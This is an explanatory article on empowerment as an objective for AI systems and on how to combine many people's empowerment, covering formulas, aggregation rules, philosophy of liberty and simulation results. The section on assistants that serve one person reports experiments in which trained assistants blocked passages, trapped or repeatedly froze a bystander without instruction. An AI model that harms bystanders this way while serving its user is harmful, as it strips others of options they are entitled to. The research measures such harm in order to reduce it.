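# Aggregating empowerment across people, future generations and nonhuman beings

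## What empowerment measures and what it means to aggregate it

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a drive that an animal or a robot might follow when it has no particular task. Other researchers later proposed that an AI system could aim to raise the empowerment of the people around it, so that they have more power over their own lives, whatever they decide to do with it. That aim is fairly simple to state for a single user. But when a system acts on a whole population, the options it opens for one person may close options for another, so it needs some way to combine many people's gains and losses into one judgement about which outcome is better. Welfare economists have long argued over similar problems. The version for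 empowerment is newer, and it may extend beyond people alive now to people not yet born, animals and digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or copies of people).

### Why anyone would make people's options the goal

The more obvious goal for an AI system is to give people what they want, which requires finding out what that is. In an assistance game, a well-known formal version of this approach, the system starts uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of possible outcomes) and learns about it from what the person does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this works only if a true utility function exists and behaviour reveals it. They cite earlier work arguing that human goals change and that an observer cannot determine them. For example, someone walking to the station with a suitcase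 may be going on holiday or leaving a marriage, and may not have decided yet.

Written rules pose a different difficulty because a robot must interpret their terms. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws say that a robot may not harm a human and must obey orders, but lawyers still argue about what counts as harm, and a robot has even less to guide it. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that the robot protect and respond to a human by attending to that human's empowerment. The robot can work this out from a model of which actions lead to which results, without interpreting the word "harm".

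Options are easier to value than goals because people value them even without a plan. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be healthy than sick and free than imprisoned, even before they know what they will do next year.

Some practical evidence suggests that this works for one user. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant without telling it what program the user had in mind. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable boilerplate has little influence over the outcome, so they trained the assistant to fill in text for as long as a language model gave the continuation a high probability, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people,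 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study was small, and the training method used the predictability of text as a proxy for empowerment. More importantly for aggregation, nobody else stood to lose options when the programmer gained some.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

The original definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. A channel turns a sent signal into a received one, perhaps with noise on the way. Its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the sent one when the sender chooses signals as well as possible. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper that set out the measure, treat an agent's actions as the sent signal and what the agent senses some steps later as the received one:

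E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is the later sensor reading. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits S gives about A. The maximum runs over every probability distribution p(a) from which the agent could draw its actions, so the result describes what the agent could do rather than what it does.

One bit of empowerment is a free choice between two certain outcomes, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Four actions with four different outcomes therefore give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while four actions that all end in the same outcome give log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Counting actions is therefore not enough. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin,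 Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates this with an agent that has a hundred actions but no control at all, because it always perceives the same result.

The same paper uses a small grid world as an example. An agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. If the grid holds a box that the agent can see and push, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because the agent now partly controls where the box ends up. This gain disappears if the agent's sensor does not register the box. Empowerment therefore depends on the world, on how many steps ahead one looks, and on what one counts as a perceivable difference. It falls to zero when the agent dies, because every action then has the same effect.

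Randomness lowers empowerment but doesn't always reduce it to zero. For example, a two-setting switch that never fails gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does what the agent intends only nine times in ten, and the opposite otherwise, the standard formula for channel capacity gives about 0.53 bits.

The definition of empowerment makes no reference to what people might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct cases in which an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment chooses an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to all the person's possible goals, even though another interface would let the person attain every goal they might hold. Such an assistant would choose a panel that controls a thousand decorative lights over one that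 controls working heating and a door lock.

### Individual power, which starts from goals

Heitzig and Potham responded to this gap with a second measure. A goal, in their sense, is a condition that the world could meet, such as the door being open. Each person has a long list of possible goals, and the system never tries to find out which one is real. For each goal g it estimates how likely the person would be to attain g if they were trying to, given a model of how people behave and given the system's own conduct. That probability, C(g), lies between 0 and 1, with a discount for goals that take longer to reach. Individual power is then

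I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for sure has log₂ k bits, so four sure goals again come to 2 bits.

The logarithm makes power add up across separate parts of a life. A person with four sure options at work and eight independent ones at home has 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Heitzig and Potham take this additivity as an axiom and derive the logarithm from it and other requirements, such as that adding an unreachable goal to the list must change nothing.

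The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a choice between two sure outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different possible results between them, channel capacity is 1 bit in both situations, because the result always reveals which option the person chose. With ζ = 2, individual power is 1 bit for the sure outcomes but 0 bits for the tosses, because each of the four goals has probability one half, the squares of these probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. (The comparison with channel capacity is calculated here from the two published formulas.) Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that a small ζ favours having many goals moderately within reach, while a large ζ favours goals that the person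 can attain almost certainly.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because of its symmetry. With ζ = 2, the formula gives −2 bits when chance alone decides among four equally likely outcomes and +2 bits when a person decides alone. Negative values arise only in such one-shot examples. In their full model, the present state always satisfies at least one possible goal, so power cannot fall below zero.

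Individual power also depends on human error, through the model of behaviour. Suppose a system decides how many options to offer someone who often but not always picks the intended one. Channel capacity rises with every option added, but individual power rises and then falls, because a long menu makes slips more likely. Heitzig and Potham derive a best menu length of roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With illustrative values of β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives the person 2.4 bits of individual power. A menu of 100 would give the same person only 1.5 bits, although its channel capacity is 6.6 bits.

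If a person errs 10% of the time and delay is only slightly discounted, a system that maximizes individual power would ask the person to confirm an order once before carrying it out, while a system that maximizes channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

These gains require somebody to supply a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, and people also dispute whether a count of goals means the same thing for two different people. Neither measure replaces the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power gives a lower bound on empowerment, so a person who can reliably attain many distinct goals must have considerable influence. The converse doesn't hold, because a person can have a great deal of influence and attain nothing. In simulations of random one-step environments, the two measures and a third that lies between them were correlated, but they agreed on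 the best state only about half the time. The paper does not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself, which seems right given that evidence.

### How much of this researchers can compute

Researchers can calculate channel capacity exactly in small worlds with few states. In larger worlds the standard algorithm becomes impractical because, for each state the agent might reach, it needs a model of what every course of action leads to and a search over all ways of mixing those actions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) notes that most work in complex settings has instead estimated effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of behaviours sends into the future. The original definition uses potential empowerment, the most information that any behaviour could send.

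In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment with a system that learns a set of skills, meaning behaviours with recognizably different results. The amount of information the results give about which skill was used is an approximate lower bound on the empowerment of the state where the skill began. A second part of the system learns to seek out states with high estimates. In a version of Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, the agent gathered materials, made tools and built shelters without any reward from the game. It reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that also used no game rewards.

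The researchers chose by hand what the measure covered, and the results depended on that choice. In Crafter they measured control only over the agent's inventory, because a measure that covered health would also have rewarded skill at losing health. A simulated four-legged robot with a football went to the middle of the arena when the measure covered all its joints and positions, and to the ball when the measure covered only the ball. The same choice would arise for people, because a system that measures control over money will protect different things from one that measures control over time.

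All of this concerns one agent's control over its own simulated world. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation of their measures for humans to later work, so researchers can define and reason about an aggregate for a real population but cannot yet calculate it with any confidence.

### From one person to many

A steward is a highly capable AI system that acts on a whole population's options according to some objective. It might run a city's transport, advise a government or manage an economy, and its decisions will change many people's power at once. It needs an aggregation rule to compare the results, which turns many individuals' levels of power into one ranking of outcomes. Most of the argument works with either channel capacity or individual power as the measure, as long as each person has a number in bits.

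Suppose a steward can bring about one of three situations for three people. Under (4, 3, 1), they have 4, 3 and 1 bits of empowerment, so they can choose among 16, 8 and 2 outcomes that they can bring about with certainty. Under (8, 1, 0), one person can choose among 256 outcomes, another between two, and the last has no choice. Under (2, 2, 2), each can choose among four. The sum rule ranks these situations by total power, however it is distributed. Maximin ranks them by the power of the least empowered person. An inequality-averse rule counts a gain for a weaker person more than an equal gain for a stronger one, to a degree set by a parameter ξ (xi), here equal to 1.

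| Allocation (bits) | Total | Least empowered person | Inequality-averse score, ξ = 1 | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | 8 | 1 | 0.54 | Inequality-averse rule |
| (8, 1, 0) | 9 | 0 | −0.59 | Sum rule |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0.42 | Maximin |

The allocations are invented for illustration, and the inequality-averse scores are calculated with Heitzig and Potham's published formula. Each rule ranks a different situation first, although the facts are the same. A more accurate measure of power would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how to weigh people against each other. A fourth approach limits what the steward may do to anyone before any totals are considered. For instance, requiring at least 1 bit for everyone would rule out (8, 1, 0) and allow the other two.

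Critics worry that a steward of this kind would choose winners. One complaint is that some people would finish with far more power than others, as in (8, 1, 0). The other, which is the full sense of "choosing winners", is that the steward would decide whose options grow at whose expense, in a way the losers could not contest.

The complaint about who decides still applies when the result is equal. If the three people start at (4, 3, 1) and the steward moves them to (2, 2, 2), the first two lose options. If those two have no means of objecting, the steward has chosen who gains and who loses. The complaint may also apply when the rule is precise. All three rules in the table are anonymous, meaning that the score stays the same when people swap places, and Heitzig and Potham require this of any acceptable rule. Anonymity keeps favouritism out of the formula, but it also means that (4, 3, 1)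 and (1, 3, 4) tie. When both are possible, something other than the formula has to determine which person gets 4 bits and which gets 1.

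## How one person's options shrink another's

A steward needs to weigh people against each other only when widening one person's options narrows another's. If every gain brought an equal loss elsewhere, the total amount of empowerment would never change, and the steward could decide only how to distribute it. Most situations fall between that case and one in which nobody's gain reduces anyone else's options.

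Salge, Glackin and Polani use simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues to describe what happens when agents share a world and each maximize their own empowerment. In some worlds, one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense. In others, selfish agents all end up with high empowerment. In still others, the agents settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

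The same neighbours can also both help and hinder an agent. In one of Capdepuy's simulations, agents on a grid could sense only how crowded each direction was. An agent far from all the others had nothing to sense, so its actions made no difference it could perceive, while an agent in a dense crowd could not move. Agents that evolved to maximize their own empowerment formed structured groups between these extremes.

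### Other people's actions as noise

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat a shared world rather like a set of telephone calls with crosstalk. Each agent sends its actions to its own future, but its neighbours' actions leak into the line. Engineers call this an interference channel. In the simplest case, where an agent senses a single quantity, its empowerment in bits is

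E = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + I))

where S is the strength of the agent's own influence on that quantity, N is ordinary noise, and I is the strength of the other agents' influence on the same quantity. Suppose that S = 15 and N = 1. An agent without neighbours has I = 0, and therefore ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. A neighbour with I = 4 brings this down to ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. (This is the published formula reduced to one quantity, with invented numbers.)

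The formula treats other agents only as noise, so a busier neighbour can never raise an agent's empowerment in a given situation. A neighbour can help only by changing the situation, for instance by bringing the agent to a place where its own actions have more effect. Each agent's best choice also depends on what the others are doing, so the method adjusts the agents one after another until none could gain by changing alone.

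The first simulation joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic cord. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured control over its own angle. When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger pendulum swung upright and stayed there, and the cord restrained the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together and had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant pendulum had. Shah and colleagues also had one pendulum maximize the other's empowerment instead of its own. The helped pendulum could then stand upright even with a motor too weak to do so when both were selfish.

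The second simulation used a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. When the agents followed only that tendency, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment fell steadily as agents lost control of their own headings. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed substantially higher. Total empowerment was therefore not fixed, because conformity reduced the whole flock's options without increasing anyone else's.

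A third simulation looks more like a transfer of empowerment. In a flock of 100 agents, all the others maximized the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose and the leader moved against the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom to choose their direction.

Interference in the flock was also very local. Agents at moderate distances influenced each other roughly 700 times less than close neighbours did, and distant agents hardly at all. If people resemble the flock, most conflict over options will be between people who share a home, a workplace or a road, though markets and governments also connect people who never meet. The model probably overstates conflict among people who can talk, because its agents cannot ask about each other's plans or take turns. A neighbour whose plans are known interferes much less than one who acts at random.

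### When an assistant serves only one person

A manager's AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate, although nobody asked it to get in their way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this kind of effect bystander disempowerment: a fall in the empowerment of someone the assistant is not assisting. They measure the fall against a reference policy, meaning some other way in which the assistant could have behaved:

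D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

Here J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later moments counting slightly less. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference in the experiments was an assistant that acted at random.

The measure can detect losses that a list of reachable places would miss. A colleague might still get into every meeting room during the week, but only at times the assistant happens to leave free. The colleague's empowerment has then fallen, because their own choices no longer affect which room they get.

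To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a 5×5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk by the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arrival and then receive a new goal elsewhere. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained assistants on two objectives, maximizing the user's empowerment and inferring the user's goal to help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

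The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, without a body on the grid | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

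The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. The choice of objective mattered most for the assistants with the most ways to act.

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. It also has no body that could block a path. Among assistants that inferred the user's goal, the rate fell only from 61% to 58%, perhaps because they attended only to that goal whatever their abilities.

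The gap widened when the assistants could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The other assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moves at random. If that explanation is right, the low figure of 27% is partly due to how the researchers built the estimate, and an assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might find freezing useful.

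The researchers also looked closely at some of the worst layouts and found a different mechanism at each level of capability:

- An assistant that could only push sent boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximized the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.
- An assistant that could push and pull arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. The result varied a good deal between training runs.
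- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had nothing to gain by moving the box.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly, whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The trapped bystander differs from the other cases because the assistant did nothing to them. The case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were an assistant that never acts, the bystander would have lost nothing. A steward that used a reference policy to constrain its own behaviour would face the same choice of baseline.

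Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the bystander loses empowerment. They define a trade-off action as one that, compared with the reference assistant, raises the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least δ. Closing a passage that the bystander needs is one example, if doing so helps the user. Suppose that the trained assistant takes η more trade-off actions over an episode than the reference assistant does, and that everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε. The bystander then ends up worse off whenever η × δ is greater than ε. For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits outweigh gains of up to 2 bits elsewhere.

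The proof is almost routine, because the assumption about ε already covers everything that could offset the losses. It doesn't predict which assistants will do harm, but it shows that conflict in the environment is not enough to cause it. The assistant also has to act on the opportunities for harm that arise, which fits the large differences between objectives in the table.

There are good reasons to doubt that the percentages would hold for real assistants. The grids are tiny, and the simulated people never adapt, whereas a real colleague would complain about the meeting rooms or start booking earlier. The program that generated the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap them, so moving boxes matters more than it would in a typical room. The measure also covers only three steps. To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers varied that person's first move, let everyone move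 at random afterwards, and recorded where the person ended up. This would miss a slow loss of options, such as the loss of a skill or a career.

The rates also measure how often bystanders lost options and not how much they lost, since any positive D counts. An assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could still cross that line in many layouts by chance. For this reason the rates near one half are weaker evidence than the 96%. What the experiment does establish is that an assistant can disempower someone without any instruction to do so, and that the amount of harm depends heavily on the objective its designers choose. (Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective reduced the harm in a further test, at some cost to the user.)

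### Whether the total is fixed

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that the total amount of liberty never changes, so people can only redistribute it. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* quotes his starting point from his book *An Essay on Rights*: "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom." Every action has physical components. Sitting on a park bench at noon, for example, requires the bench and the space around it at that moment. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), a blog post on libertarian theory, reconstructs the next step, on which someone is free to act only if they possess the action's physical components, or would possess them if they tried. If one person possesses them, nobody else does. So if one person is free to use the bench at noon, others are unfree to use it then.

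Ian Carter agrees with Steiner that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, but denies that the sum is constant, since it can vary with the structure of property rights, among other things. Carter also answers G. A. Cohen, who argued that a group can be collectively unfree although each member is free. For example, ten people may each be free to take the last seat on a bus, but they cannot all take it. Carter replies that any truth in such claims can be restated in terms of individuals. Once somebody sits down, each of the other nine is unfree to take that seat. Carter reprinted Steiner's 1983 essay on computing personal liberty in the anthology *Freedom* (2007).

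We can use empowerment to check the two positions, at least for power measured in bits. Suppose a building has eight lights, each with its own switch. Each switch gives 1 bit to whoever controls it, so the residents have 8 bits in total however they share out the switches, and Steiner's thesis holds exactly.

A staircase light with a switch at each end is different, because either switch reverses the light. Suppose that Ann lives upstairs and Ben downstairs:

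- If each can rely on the other to leave the light alone, Ann can decide whether it is on, and so can Ben. Each has 1 bit, and the total is 2.
- If both flip their switches at random, neither can determine the result. Each has 0 bits, and so does the total.
- If the landlord disconnects Ben's switch, Ann has 1 bit and Ben has none.

(These figures follow from the definition of channel capacity.) With one light throughout, the total ranges from 0 to 2 bits depending on how people behave and who has access. So for empowerment, Carter is right that totals can vary and that property rules are one of the reasons. The example also shows a problem with adding up individual figures. Ann and Ben together can never do more than switch one light on or off, which is 1 bit, but in the first case their figures add up to 2 because each is calculated on the assumption that the other person doesn't interfere.

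A defender of Steiner could reply that bits measure ability, while liberty depends only on whether other people prevent someone from acting. On that view, someone who never learned to read is still free to read. This reply may save the thesis about liberty, but a steward that maximizes empowerment is maximizing ability.

### When people want opposite things

Ann and Ben may well agree about the staircase light, but power is scarcest where people's goals directly oppose each other, and a theorem covers that case. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) defines a player's POWER (the capitals mark a technical term) as the best reward the player could expect, given how everyone else behaves, averaged over the goals the player might have. Someone on a team project has high POWER if their teammates will do whatever they ask and low POWER if their teammates will sabotage the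 project. POWER is measured in reward and empowerment in bits, so the theorem does not transfer directly to empowerment, although both measures concern what someone could do if they chose.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proves that the players' total POWER is at least c, and equals c exactly when they are at a Nash equilibrium. In chess, for example, two beginners cannot both win, but each has the power to win because good play would beat the other's mistakes. This surplus disappears when neither player makes mistakes.

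In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match, and the second wins a point from the first if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player is already winning and the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. The total is 2, although the players' rewards always add up to 0. If both choose at random, neither can do better than break even on average, and the total is 0. These figures are calculated from the published definition. The amount by which total POWER exceeds total reward always equals the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone.

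A player who improves therefore gains no POWER and only deprives the others of a chance to exploit mistakes. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. If capable assistants helped everyone bargain or litigate better, people might lose options they now have only because their opponents make errors. Total POWER is also an awkward thing to maximize, since in such games it is lowest when everyone plays well.

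Few situations outside games and contests are purely constant-sum. At the other extreme, all players want the same outcome. *Game-Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up post from the same project, proposes a measure for the cases in between. It takes the highest total reward the players can reach together and subtracts the total they would have if each could get their own best outcome at the same time. The score is 0 when everyone wants the same outcome. In the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray, the first total is 4 and the second is 6, so the score is −2. The post leaves open how this score relates to the scarcity of POWER, so the theorem applies to constant-sum situations but gives little information about the mixed ones in which most people live.

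### Positional goods and shared goods

Whether options are scarce therefore depends partly on what they are for. People can have a positional good only relative to others, so nobody can create more first places in a queue, top ranks in an exam or offices of mayor for everyone who wants one. *Zero Sum Is a Misnomer* gives elections as an example of something that only transfers power, much as theft only transfers property. It adds that such a transfer can still change people's combined welfare, because a resource can matter more to one person than to another.

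A steward cannot make everyone mayor, but it may be able to change how much depends on being mayor. If the mayor decides who may open a shop, the candidates who lose the election lose options far beyond the office itself. They would lose less if anyone could open a shop, even though the town would still have only one mayor.

Knowledge is different, because the person who shares it still has it. Suppose each of 100 villagers knows how to reach 4 places, and someone publishes a map showing the way to 16. Each villager goes from 2 bits to 4, which adds 200 bits in all, and the mapmaker loses nothing. Vaccines and public roads can work similarly. None of these gains requires the steward to decide whose options should shrink.

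Even so, the same knowledge can be shared in one use and positional in another. If all the villagers take the same shortcut at eight in the morning, each makes the others' journeys less predictable, as in the interference model. If the map shows where a single plot of land is for sale, it is most useful to whoever reads it first. Teaching every villager to read would let them all understand contracts, but it would not create a second clerk's job in a village that has only one.

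## The case for maximizing total empowerment

Publishing the villagers' map adds 200 bits and costs nobody anything, so a steward needs no theory of fairness to approve of it. The sum rule applies the same accounting to choices that have losers, and the steward picks whatever makes this total largest:

W = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Here Eᵢ is the empowerment of person i in bits, and n is the number of people.

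### Why add everyone's bits together

The sum rule counts each bit of empowerment equally, whoever holds it, so rank and popularity don't affect the total. Every gain also raises the total by its full amount. Under maximin, (2, 2, 6) is no better than (2, 2, 2), because the least empowered person has 2 bits either way. The inequality-averse score does rise when the third person gains those 4 bits, but giving that person another 4 would add only about 0.04 to it (with ξ = 1).

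The steward can also evaluate groups separately. If a new bus route affects only one city, the steward doesn't need to know how much power people have in the next one. Heitzig and Potham make this an axiom called independence, under which a person who has the same power in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Their inequality-averse total satisfies the axiom too.

Adding bits also lets the steward consider different parts of people's lives separately. Suppose Ann has 3 bits at work and none at home, while Ben has none at work and 3 at home. The work and home totals are 3 each, and the overall total is 6. If work and home do not affect each other, two departments could maximize the overall total by each maximizing its own subtotal. Heitzig and Potham note that their own aggregate can add up in this way only when there is a single person. The disadvantage is that neither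 department would have a reason to check whether the same person comes last in both areas.

This division of labour could matter if many AI systems shared the job. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that systems designed to empower humanity broadly would have similar goals, so they would coordinate more easily than systems that each serve particular people. Any shared rule would bring some of that benefit, but a sum of bits would also let the systems split the work by city or by area of life, as long as the parts are independent.

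### Adding bits and adding options

A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu implies that a continuous ranking which satisfies independence, and which rises with each person's power, must be based on the sum of some function of each person's power, but independence doesn't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham also require that the ranking stay the same if all of everyone's goals become harder to attain by the same factor. They prove that this leaves three families of functions. If y is the effective number of goals a person can attain, the steward may add up y raised to a positive exponent, the logarithm of y, or y raised to a negative exponent with a minus sign in front. The first family includes adding options, the second is adding bits, and the third is the inequality-averse total.

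Adding bits is the same as multiplying everyone's options together and taking the logarithm, because log₂ a + log₂ b = log₂(a × b). For the three allocations from the first section, the figures are:

| Allocation (bits) | Options | Total bits | Product of options | Total options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | 16, 8, 2 | 8 | 256 | 26 |
| (8, 1, 0) | 256, 2, 1 | 9 | 512 | 259 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 64 | 12 |

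Both totals put (8, 1, 0) first, but its product of options is only twice that of (4, 3, 1), while its total number of options is about ten times as large. If the most powerful person had 6 bits instead of 8, total bits would be higher for (4, 3, 1), at 8 against 7, but total options would still be higher for the unequal allocation (6, 1, 0), at 67 against 26.

So a sum of bits already penalizes inequality in options. Three people with 4 options each have 12 in total, as do three people with 10, 1 and 1, but the equal split gives 6 bits and the unequal one about 3.3. To justify taking away one of somebody's last two options, the steward would have to double someone else's, which means giving 256 more to a person who has 256. If the steward summed options instead, giving that person two more would be enough.

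Engineers use a similar family of rules to divide a wireless network's capacity among users. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) describes a version with one parameter, α. Setting α = 0 maximizes the users' total data rate, α = 1 maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their rates, and letting α grow without limit favours the worst-off user. If we applied these rules to numbers of options, α = 0 would mean adding options and α = 1 would mean adding bits. Adding bits therefore falls between maximizing total options and favouring whoever has the fewest, although it ignores how the bits themselves are distributed.

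Heitzig and Potham give two further axioms, either of which rules out both sums. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must improve the total. Under the second, some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. A defender of adding bits has to reject both, and has a fair argument against the first. Moving one bit from a person with 8 bits to a person with 1 cuts the stronger person's options from 256 to 128 and raises the weaker person's from 2 to 4. The transfer destroys 128 options to create 2, and it isn't obvious that a steward must call this an improvement. The second axiom is harder to dismiss, because without it a large enough gain to an equally powerful person could make up for any loss, including the loss of a person's last choice.

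### What carries over from Harsanyi's argument

The best-known argument for adding up welfare comes from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, and an impartial planner does so too. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone affected is indifferent. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

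The same mathematics applies to any numerical measure, including bits of empowerment. If a steward ranks gambles by the expected value of its objective, and treats two gambles as equally good whenever they give each person the same expected number of bits, its objective must be a weighted sum of bits. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives the sum rule.

The premise about indifference is the problem. A guaranteed 2 bits and a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits have the same expected number of bits, so the steward must treat them as equally good. But the guarantee gives a person four options, while the toss leaves them with either sixteen options or no choice at all, and many people would refuse it. Harsanyi's premise avoids this problem because economists construct a person's utility function from the gambles that the person would accept, so it already reflects their preferences about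 risk. Bits aren't constructed that way, so a steward who applies the premise to power overrides those preferences.

If people dislike such gambles, Harsanyi's theorem counts against summing their bits. Each person's utility then rises more and more slowly as they gain bits, so a planner who adds up utility will favour the less empowered.

Harsanyi also imagined someone choosing a society without knowing which position they will occupy in it, with an equal chance of each. This person would expect 3 bits in (8, 1, 0) and about 2.7 in (4, 3, 1). But the first society carries a one-in-three chance of having no choice, so they would not choose it unless they cared only about the average.

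Another gap is that a person's utility can cover everything they care about, while bits also count control over things they don't care about, such as the thousand decorative lights. Such control would raise every term in the sum without making anyone better off. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports adding bits only for someone who already believes that bits are what matters and that risk to those bits is unimportant.

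### A test with a user and a bystander

Researchers have tried summed empowerment only on a very small scale. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, although the earlier paper added up something different. It concerned artificial agents that work as a team and tend to fail when a partner does something unexpected. To make the agents more responsive, van der Heiden and colleagues gave them one of two bonuses on top of the reward for the task:

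- Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. For each agent, the researchers summed this over all its partners.
- Joint empowerment is a single channel capacity, from the combined actions of all the agents to the next state of the world. It treats the group as one organism.

Agents with these bonuses earned higher rewards sooner and succeeded more often in three cooperative tasks. But neither bonus would suit a steward. Transfer empowerment is high when people react reliably to what others do, as they do when they obey orders. Joint empowerment doesn't measure whether any individual has power. Ann and Ben have 1 bit of joint empowerment over their staircase light even when both flip it at random, because together they could control it.

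Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts of their grid worlds, where a person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these layouts, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

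This is decent evidence that counting bystanders helps them, but it shows little about how often it would help elsewhere. The user-only assistant harmed the bystander in nearly all of these layouts, far more often than in the main experiment, so the test covers unusually severe conflicts. In one layout shown in detail, counting the bystander reduced the user's empowerment as well as their reward, although both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

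The summed objective also gives the bystander no guarantee. It protects the bystander only when the bystander would lose more than the user would gain. If an action would give the user 3 bits and deprive the bystander of 2, an assistant that maximized the sum would take it.

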